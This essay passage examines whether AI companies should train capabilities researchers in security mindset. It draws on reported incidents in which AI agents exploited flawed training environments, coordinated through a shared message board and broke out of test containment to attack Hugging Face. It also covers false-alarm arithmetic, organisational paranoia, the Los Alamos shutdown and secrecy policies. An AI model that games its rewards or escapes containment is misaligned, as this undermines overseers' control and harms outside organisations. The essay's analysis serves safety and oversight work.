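Around the same time, Anthropic froze its training environments for about a month and asked the people who had built them to test and fix them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems including broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. This exercise comes closer than anything else the companies describe to giving capabilities researchers practice in doubting their own designs. It also showed that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about an environment as false alarms. Anthropic is making warnings harder to dismiss, but does not mention teaching reviewers to judge them better.

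None of these responses includes a course for staff. OpenAI's plan of action covers training at length, but only the training of models. Irregular is setting up a small internal team to challenge the company's assumptions about security and containment, but that is not training for all its staff. The companies may teach their employees in ways they do not announce.

Government guidance from the autumn focuses more on people. On 16 October the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. One is to prepare the organisation and its staff to respond to incidents. The agencies recommend drills, and a structured risk assessment before each training run or test, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent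 Goes Off-Script*. They also advise companies to assume, when designing controls, that agents will often find and exploit mistakes. Participants in a NIST workshop discussed tabletop exercises about AI agent failures, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The workshop took place in May, before the attack on Hugging Face.

Drills prepare people to react after something goes wrong. The risk assessments are more relevant to security mindset because they give researchers a regular occasion to write a threat model while they can still change the design. Staff at New York City Cyber Command put many of their own ideas into practice after a threat-modeling exercise.

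OpenAI may also have become more willing to heed warnings. In late September the company delayed the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because its researchers had raised safety concerns, the Associated Press reports. But this is one case, it followed months of bad publicity, and the researchers may have been safety specialists rather than capabilities researchers.

### A shortage of mindset or of structure?

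The incidents fit two explanations. One is that the companies' staff lacked security mindset, so they assumed an open connection was closed, patched a service they should have removed, and saw warnings without understanding them. OpenAI makes a similar general point, that security gaps can arise when the person changing a system lacks "security context". The other explanation is that the companies lacked monitoring, clear responsibilities and enough layers of protection, so ordinary mistakes had serious results. Security experts quoted by Simmons (2026), in *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say*, gave the second explanation. So did a manager at the security company Forescout, who argues in TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* that instructions and policies cannot make up for weak infrastructure.

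This section considers the decisions one at a time. It gives questions that a trained person might have asked, and rules that would have worked even if nobody had asked those questions.

| Decision | Question | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Give an agent a task it cannot finish | What will it try instead? | Confirm that tasks are solvable, or reward stopping safely |
| Let separate agents share one service | What else could they use it for? | Isolate or remove shared services |
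| Rely on a partner to close the connection | How do we know it is closed? | Test the connection before every run |
| Let the test continue on 27 June | What would we see if containment had failed? | Pause unless the alarm is clearly false |
| Run example tasks on random web pages | Who acts on what the model submits? | Use copies of pages, or block submissions |

The rules look like a better use of effort than training against these particular failures. They do not depend on anyone's alertness, and most are a small burden compared with the harm from an incident. elspood found something similar with web applications, where the best solution was usually to make the mistake impossible. The decision of 27 June is especially hard to blame on a lack of training for capabilities researchers, because incident responders made it.

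But a rule can help only after somebody has thought of it, and the companies adopted most of theirs after the damage. Anthropic's effort in April had generous staffing, support from senior leadership and strict criteria for when each team could return to its old work. By Anthropic's own account, the effort overlooked some tests, especially those run by other companies. More engineers working through the same list of tasks would probably have overlooked them too. The company needed someone to ask which of its models were running in places not on the list.

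That person did not have to be a capabilities researcher, so the incidents give only limited support to a course for all capabilities researchers. They do support teaching the people who design tasks, training environments and tests, because some of the assumptions that failed were theirs. An instructor could also use the incidents as teaching material, for example by describing OpenAI's set-up as it was on 7 May, leaving out what happened next, and asking the class how the set-up might fail.

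### What disclosed failures leave out

The questions in the table are easy to write in hindsight. Before the incidents, a careful researcher could have listed dozens of equally plausible problems, most of which would never have occurred. The case reports don't show whether someone trained in security mindset would have picked out the ones that did.

Public reports also leave out successes, because nobody writes one when a researcher notices an open connection and closes it. A company whose staff have excellent habits might appear in the news more often than a careless one that reviews nothing and so finds nothing to disclose. Anthropic found its three incidents by searching for them, and the two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

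The published cases are a tiny part of the total. By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Many may be trivial. Companies and journalists choose which incidents to describe in detail, and dramatic break-ins are more likely to get attention than badly designed rewards. After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two cases in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. Later disclosures have made a pattern more plausible, but they do not show how common each cause is.

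Companies also have legal and commercial reasons to prefer some explanations to others. A misconfigured test embarrasses an AI company less than a model that knowingly does harm, as does an unknown software flaw compared with an ignored warning. In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's aims, but by the end of August it described them as both.

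Irregular's account drew more serious criticism. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, pointed out in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that the firm had given three explanations for the clash of names: its check had failed, the website was too obscure to find, and new websites can appear after engineers design a test. He thought only one could be the real cause. If the check failed, better habits might have helped, but if the website did not exist when the engineers chose the name, they could not have found it then, however suspicious they were. Irregular also did not say how many incidents there had been.

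Independent investigators have so far studied mainly how the AI agents behaved. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. The investigation focused on 7 to 13 July, the period that OpenAI had defined as relevant. The human decisions that matter most for staff training came earlier, in May, June and the first days of July, and the public knows about them almost entirely from OpenAI. METR has since called for companies to log such incidents and for independent researchers to investigate the worst ones, according to The Decoder, but these investigations would also focus on why the models misbehaved.

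Anthropic says that it follows a "blameless postmortem culture", in which an organisation looks for causes without punishing individuals. This practice is worth keeping because it encourages people to admit mistakes. But a report can protect individuals and still record, for example, that the researcher who approved a test had no security experience and was given two hours for the task. None of the public accounts includes such details, so outsiders cannot tell whether the people involved lacked knowledge, time or authority.

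Near misses would be better evidence of whether the training works than disasters explained in hindsight. The American agencies define a near miss as an event that did not become an incident but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. A company could record who noticed each near miss, whether anyone had asked them to look, what training they had, and how long someone with authority took to act. After a year, it could compare trained and untrained staff who did similar work. If the trained researchers reported more real problems without being asked, that would suggest the training helps.

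## When vigilance harms an organisation

Researchers who have learned to look for flaws will report more of them, including some that do not exist, and checking these false alarms takes time away from work on real problems. A vigilant organisation can also become so secretive that colleagues cannot check one another's work, or come to distrust its own staff. Training in security mindset could worsen each of these harms, though most of the evidence about them comes from outside AI.

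### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a team reviews 1,000 components of an AI system, and 10 of them have a dangerous flaw. The reviewers catch 8 of the 10, but they wrongly flag 10% of the 990 sound components, or 99. Only 8 of their 107 warnings are correct. The reviewers judge most components correctly, yet an engineer who receives one of their warnings should expect it to be wrong, because sound components are much more common than flawed ones. The table changes one assumption at a time.

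| Case | Alarms | Real alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 107 | 8 | 7% |
| Reviewers catch all 10 flaws | 109 | 10 | 9% |
| Reviewers wrongly flag only 1% of sound components | 18 | 8 | 44% |
| 100 of the 1,000 components are flawed | 170 | 80 | 47% |

Warnings become much more believable when people flag fewer sound components by mistake, while catching every flaw adds little. A course that only teaches people to imagine more failures could therefore make their warnings less useful.

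The low share of real alarms matters most when time is short. If the engineers can investigate only 18 alarms and pick them at random, they will probably find one or two flaws in the original example. They would find all 8 if reviewers wrongly flagged only 1%. With enough time, they could investigate all 107 alarms in the original example, about 13 for each real flaw. That effort is reasonable if the flaw could cause a catastrophe.

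A second reviewer could check each flagged component first. If this reviewer is as accurate as the first and their mistakes are independent, about 16 alarms will remain, 6 of them real. This saves the company a great deal of work, but the second reviewer will wrongly dismiss one or two of the flaws the first one caught.

People who receive mostly false alarms may also stop taking alarms seriously. This might help explain why Anthropic's reviewers dismissed some correct warnings about training environments, and why OpenAI's staff let a test continue after the alarm of 27 June. It would be useful to know how many false alarms each group normally dealt with.

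The last row of the table may be the closest to training environments. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using, and if most of those flags were correct, looking for flaws in them is much more worthwhile than in the original example.

### Suspicion of colleagues

Security professionals have reported that their habits of mind caused tension at work, and experiments suggest one way this could happen. Kramer (1994), in *The Sinister Attribution Error*, studied how people come to see hostile intentions in harmless events. He had 56 business students sit in a dark room and watch a dot on a screen. Each believed that five other people were playing and that players could move the dot with joysticks. Everyone would earn one cent per second while the dot stayed in the centre. If it moved into one player's segment of the screen, that player would earn 1.5 cents and the others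 half a cent.

In fact the joysticks did nothing and the dot never moved. It seemed to drift because small eye movements make a still point of light appear to move in the dark. Halfway through, Kramer asked a random half of the students to write about the other players' motives, intentions and strategies, and the rest to write about their experience with computers. Half of each group believed a camera was recording them.

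| What the students wrote about | Camera? | Average number of times they thought someone had cheated | Average time they thought cheating had moved the dot, out of about 700 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | No | 35 | 385 |
| Motives | No | 64 | 520 |
| Computers | Yes | 53 | 507 |
| Motives | Yes | 58 | 537 |

The students who had written about motives were also more confident in their judgements, although they had learned nothing new. Kramer suggests that people may take the effort they put into thinking as a sign that they are right.

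These results suggest that staff who spend an afternoon imagining which of their colleagues might steal a model may come away more suspicious and more certain, without having learned anything about those colleagues. An exercise on how a model might exploit a reward function carries less of this risk, because nobody in the room is a suspect. Organisers of a course for capabilities researchers could focus most exercises on systems, and leave suspicions about individuals to a few people with a duty to investigate them fairly.

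But Kramer designed the game to make cheating plausible, and even the least suspicious group reported dozens of cases. He also points out that dwelling on other people's motives may increase trust in groups where people already trust one another. The experiment shows that suspicion can grow without evidence, but it doesn't show that this usually happens at work.

In a separate study of 204 business students, Kramer found that first-year students were more inclined to take a slight personally if it came from a second-year student than from another first-year. Second-year students made no such distinction. Both groups still thought innocent explanations more likely. If newcomers to companies react similarly, an AI company that is hiring quickly should take particular care to explain its monitoring and access rules. Kramer also suggests, though he did not test it, that formal procedures meant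 to build trust can undermine it by implying that people will not behave well without them.

Kramer, a social psychologist at Stanford, later wrote about *Organizational paranoia*, his name for heightened and exaggerated distrust within an organisation. *Paranoid project and program managers perform and succeed* (Forman and Discenza, 2014) describes his argument for "prudent paranoia", a constructive suspicion that acts as an early warning and prompts people to find out more. But when paranoia is extreme, people spend enormous amounts of time trying to work out what others really mean.

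Whether suspicion helps or harms an organisation seems to depend mostly on how people act on it. In an interview with Mooney (2014), Kramer advised anyone with a suspicion to look for evidence against it, talk to people who interpret the facts differently, and avoid discussing it only with those who already agree. A researcher who suspects that a training method is unsafe could follow this advice by asking its designer what would prove the suspicion wrong.

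Forman and Discenza go further and recommend that managers make their teams more paranoid. They gave a paranoia quiz to project managers, who scored on average about two standard deviations above the general population. They conclude from this that project managers are unusually perceptive about threats. But people who see threats that don't exist would also score high on such a quiz. To know whether paranoia helps managers, one would have to compare their warnings with what went wrong.

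### The Los Alamos shutdown

In July 2004, Los Alamos National Laboratory, which looks after several of America's nuclear weapon designs, stopped most of its work, partly because it thought two computer disks were missing when in fact they had never existed. The fullest account of the costs is *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor.

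Staff reported the two classified disks missing on 7 July. Two days later, managers halted many operations with nuclear materials at one site because someone had broken a safety requirement. On 14 July a laser partially blinded an undergraduate. According to laboratory officials, employees in both the disk and laser cases had disregarded procedures and then tried to cover up what had happened. On 15 July the director stopped all work with classified disks and similar storage devices. The next day he suspended all activities except those designated as critical.

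Managers and federal officials then sorted the laboratory's 384 activities by risk. They put 341 in the lowest category, including administration and unclassified computer work, and only 18 in the highest. All the low-risk work had resumed by 18 August, but some of the most hazardous work did not resume until 2005, and the shutdown officially ended on 27 May that year. The Department of Energy had meanwhile halted work with the same kinds of storage device at its other sites until those sites completed an inventory. Most of them resumed within six weeks, and they reported costs of $13.2 million.

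An investigation found that the two disks had never existed. Staff had assigned them inventory numbers, and the employees responsible later falsified the records to hide the mistake.

Nobody knows exactly what the Los Alamos shutdown cost. The laboratory estimated $121 million but left out most administrative and support costs. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the federal agency that oversees the laboratory, gave an upper limit of $370 million, which counted a whole unit as closed until its last activity had resumed. GAO judged neither figure accurate because the laboratory had not recorded how much time people spent on the shutdown. An AI company that pauses its research could avoid this gap by recording staff time spent on the pause from the first day.

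Other harms are hard to express in money. An emergency response test was a year late, and some international nuclear inspectors went to work without the training Los Alamos would have given them. Almost all the major programmes had caught up by the end of September 2005, but two warhead programmes did so partly by giving scientists less time to analyse test data and respond to surprises. So a shutdown meant to make the laboratory safer added some risk elsewhere, though the test results until then had given no cause for concern.

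The shutdown was at least partly justified. The student's injury was real, and laboratory teams found more than 3,400 safety and security concerns, over 400 of which they had to resolve before restarting the affected work. The laboratory also destroyed about 15,000 classified storage devices and moved the remaining 20,000 into 20 staffed vaults, leaving far fewer places where one could go missing. GAO blamed a long-standing attitude among staff that safety precautions were cumbersome and unnecessary.

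However, the shutdown did not end the laboratory's security problems. GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008) records that a contract employee unlawfully removed classified information from the laboratory in 2006. This one breach does not show that the shutdown failed, since there might have been more breaches without it.

The more useful criticism is that the shutdown was too broad. The director's order of 15 July covered the work that the missing disks put in doubt, but his order the next day also covered administrative staff, who did not work with lasers or plutonium. Stopping only the 43 activities that managers rated above low risk might have brought most of the benefit at a lower cost, although it could have missed problems in places that nobody thought dangerous.

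### Rules that staff work around

The attitude GAO described at Los Alamos is common in less dangerous workplaces, and employees often have understandable reasons for it. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security rules. The main factors were the burdens and benefits for the employees themselves. People tolerate only so much inconvenience for security, and comply less once they reach that limit. Beautement and colleagues call this limit the compliance budget, and argue that an organisation should use it where compliance matters most.

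Suppose researchers will tolerate an hour of security work a week, and the company's rules already take an hour. If the company adds a 20-minute form, the researchers will have to skip something. They may complete the form, because a manager looks at it, and skip a tedious check of what an AI agent can access. A rule that is harmless on its own can therefore make the organisation less secure. A course in security mindset also takes up some of that hour, so a company that introduces one might do well to remove a pointless rule at the same time.

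The budget is a metaphor based on a small number of interviews, and it probably doesn't correspond to a fixed number of minutes. *Comply or die is dead* supports the idea with a larger set of interviews, in which 126 employees gave reasons for not complying. The most important reason was that security seemed to conflict with productive work. These are the employees' own explanations, though, and some may have said they were trying to do their jobs because it sounded better than admitting they couldn't be bothered.

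Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse described another response in 2014, based on 118 interviews at a multinational company. Some employees cared about security but thought the official rules unworkable, so they made up their own. For instance, a team without a practical way to share a confidential file might put it on its own password-protected drive. The researchers called these workarounds "shadow security" because official security staff usually cannot see them. The researchers recommended learning from the workarounds instead of simply forbidding them, since each one is evidence that a rule does not fit the work.

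Security mindset training could make shadow security more common. A researcher trained to question assumptions may rightly conclude that an official rule is useless and devise something better. But the substitute may rest on an assumption that nobody else has checked, and the people responsible for the whole system won't know it exists. Training is safer if researchers can easily propose rule changes and get quick answers.

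Rules can also wear people out. In 2016 Stanton and colleagues at the US standards agency NIST reported on interviews with about 40 computer users. More than half said, without being asked, that they were weary of security. Some felt resigned or out of control, and avoided making decisions. The interviewees were members of the public with too many passwords, so the study is weak evidence about specialists who chose to work on dangerous systems. Fatigue isn't inevitable either, since the employees in *Phishing in Organizations* kept reporting suspicious emails.

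### Secrecy at AI organisations

Secrecy can keep dangerous techniques from thieves and competitors, but it also leaves fewer people to notice mistakes. In the earlier example, each person has an independent 5% chance of spotting the flaw in a training environment, so three people have a 14% chance of finding it between them, and 30 have a 79% chance. If each person also has a 0.1% chance of leaking the design, showing it to 30 people instead of three raises the chance of a leak from 0.3% to 3%. These percentages are invented, and the right choice depends on how bad a leak would be compared with the flaw. Showing the design to 30 people is clearly better if a leak would merely help a competitor, but not if it would let someone build a weapon.

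In November 2018 MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, announced through its executive director, Nate Soares, that it would keep most new results of its safety research internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. MIRI hoped to clarify basic ideas about how AI systems work, but it feared that progress on this could also help people build more capable systems, and it could not take back an idea once it was published. Soares also wanted his researchers to think without worrying at every step about whether an idea would be safe to publish.

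Jessica Taylor's 2021 account of working at MIRI gives the clearest example of this harm. She recalled that researchers were told not even to ask one another what they were working on, in case the answer revealed a secret project. They were supposed to talk instead to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. This is one former employee's account of a period before the public announcement. But if it is accurate, most colleagues could not criticise a secret project because they did not know it existed.

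At the end of 2020, MIRI said that the research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, and that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. MIRI was judging the research, not the decision to keep it secret. Open criticism might have exposed the weaknesses earlier, or the problem might have been too hard. Outsiders have seen too little of the work to tell.

Conjecture, an AI safety start-up in London, published a more detailed policy in 2022. It classed each project as secret (known only to named individuals), private (known to a defined group) or public. The security case was again that some findings would speed up dangerous AI development. With explicit labels, staff know what they may discuss and with whom, which a general atmosphere of caution leaves unclear. But the people in charge of the work still largely choose its critics. Conjecture did publish the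 policy, so outsiders could at least criticise the rules.

The largest AI companies have also become more secretive. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had tightened its security after accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of copying its models. OpenAI had divided sensitive projects into "tents", and staff had to check that a colleague belonged to the same tent before discussing a project in a shared office. It also kept some of its technology on isolated computers and required fingerprint scans to enter certain rooms. The security case for these measures is strong, because states have good reason to steal from OpenAI, and separating projects limits what one disloyal or careless employee can reveal.

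Such divisions could also hide the connections between warnings. The leaders of OpenAI's response on 5 July 2026, for instance, had not heard about the agents' message board. OpenAI has not blamed secrecy for this, and large companies often lose information even without secrecy. Still, a company that separates its teams needs someone who can see the security reports from all of them.

Strict security can slow down safety research as much as capabilities research. Much current safety work involves testing the most capable models available, and under strict rules fewer people can use those models, each experiment may need approval, and teams see less of one another's results. Some people who raise this problem still think AI companies should accept the slowdown, because otherwise very dangerous systems could easily be stolen.

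Some secrecy protects commercial interests rather than security. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, including a six-month embargo on papers about generative AI that it considered strategic. The aim was largely to protect its commercial position, though the restrictions may also have slowed the spread of dangerous techniques. Commercial secrecy can also hide safety problems. Managers may be especially reluctant to publish a finding that their company's model is unsafe, even though other developers may urgently need to know about it. One precaution would be to have someone who does not gain from a product's success decide whether a secret is really about safety.

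### Asking for a demonstration

Computer security has a slogan to counter false alarms, "POC || GTFO", which the pseudonymous writer lc recommends to AI safety researchers in *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* (2023). POC stands for "proof of concept", a working demonstration of an attack, and GTFO is a vulgar way of telling someone to leave. Under this norm, security researchers gain no status for arguing that a flaw exists until someone has demonstrated it, preferably in a real product.

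lc thinks that without such a norm, security people have good reasons to exaggerate. If they predict a disaster and are wrong, everyone forgets, but if they dismiss a danger and are wrong, everyone remembers. Alarming predictions also raise demand for their services. And beginners find it easy to invent attacks that sound convincing, because they underestimate how carefully the defenders have thought about the problem. lc compares them to chess players who "see ghosts", meaning that they imagine threats on the board which aren't there and weaken their position by defending against them.

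In lc's illustration, someone at a party warns the developer of a 1980s network program that an attacker could take control of the computer by sending more data than the program has room for. The warning is broadly right, but the specific attack described would not normally work. They agree on a defence against that attack, and a real attacker later succeeds another way.

In the second version, the developer asks for a demonstration. The partygoer spends eight weeks making the attack work against a sample program and discovers that the original idea was wrong. The excess data can overwrite a stored address that determines where the program continues, which lets the attacker redirect it to their own instructions. The two now choose to block this attack by preventing the computer from running instructions stored in that part of memory.

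lc admits that a cleverer attacker would beat this defence too. Someone with full security mindset would change the programming language so that the error became impossible, and neither character thinks of that. The demonstration gave them a correct understanding of one attack, which helps, but it did not make them question the design.

The norm can also be too strict for conventional security. Browser developers, for example, are right to fix some crashes before anyone has exploited them. An attacker may find the same flaw during the eight weeks it takes to build a demonstration. A junior researcher with a well-founded worry may also keep quiet if colleagues respond to every unproven concern with a rude slogan.

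For catastrophic risk, the main problem is that some dangers cannot be demonstrated safely. One commenter on lc's post pointed out that nobody should want a proof-of-concept misaligned superintelligence, and suggested asking people either to demonstrate a danger or to admit they are unsure. Another took almost the opposite lesson, and had become suspicious of any argument for AI doom without evidence.

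Researchers can demonstrate some dangers on a small scale, as Anthropic did with its experiment on flawed training environments. The experiment was more persuasive than an argument and harmed nobody. But such demonstrations often show something milder than the feared behaviour, and a failed demonstration may mean only that the model was too weak.

How much a failed demonstration should reassure people depends on how likely it was to succeed if the danger is real. Suppose a researcher gives a danger a 10% chance of being real. If it is real, a small experiment has an 80% chance of revealing it. When the experiment finds nothing, the probability falls to

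(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) = 0.02 / 0.92, or about 2%.

If the experiment had only a 10% chance of revealing the danger, a negative result would lower the probability that the danger exists from 10% to only about 9%. A manager who treats this result the same as one from a more sensitive experiment, as "no proof of concept", would be making a serious mistake. A fairer rule would require a demonstration when one can be done safely and with few resources, and otherwise require the researcher to say what evidence would change their mind and how confident they are.

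### Pricing precautions and admitting mistakes

A threat model could also list, beside each danger, its rough likelihood, the money and delay a defence would involve, and the new risks the defence might create. At Los Alamos, such a list might have led someone to ask what closing the low-risk offices would achieve. It would also have included the risk that delays to warhead programmes would leave scientists less time to examine test results.

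It is better to compare precautions against a catastrophe with one another than to weigh the effort each takes against the harm it prevents, because that harm is so great that almost any precaution seems worthwhile. Suppose a team has four weeks for safety work. It could spend one week checking the network connections of all its test environments, which it thinks would lower the chance of a serious escape by two percentage points, or all four weeks building a monitoring tool, which it thinks would lower the chance by three. The tool would reduce the risk more, but the check would reduce it more per week of work and leave three weeks for other safety work. The estimates will be rough, and people may adjust them to justify what they already wanted to do, so someone outside the team should review them. There does not seem to be a study of whether threat models that include estimates of the effort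 each defence takes lead to better decisions at AI companies.

False alarms also happen when people hide mistakes, and blame-free reporting addresses this cause. The Los Alamos employees who falsified the inventory turned a clerical error into an apparent theft of nuclear secrets. If they had felt able to say that they had made records for two disks that they never created, one of the reasons for the shutdown would have disappeared. But they may have had motives other than fear of punishment, and the laser accident would still have happened.

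Aviation offers a well-tried model. Since 1976 American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The scheme excludes crimes and accidents, so it does not protect people who deliberately do harm. It has collected well over a million reports, which shows that people will use such a system. Flying has also become safer, but there are many other reasons for that.

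An AI company that copied this scheme would receive more warnings, including more false ones. It would need people with time to investigate them and tell the reporters what they found. Reporters who learn why their warning was wrong are likely to judge better next time, whereas those who hear nothing may keep sending the same kind of false alarm or stop reporting.
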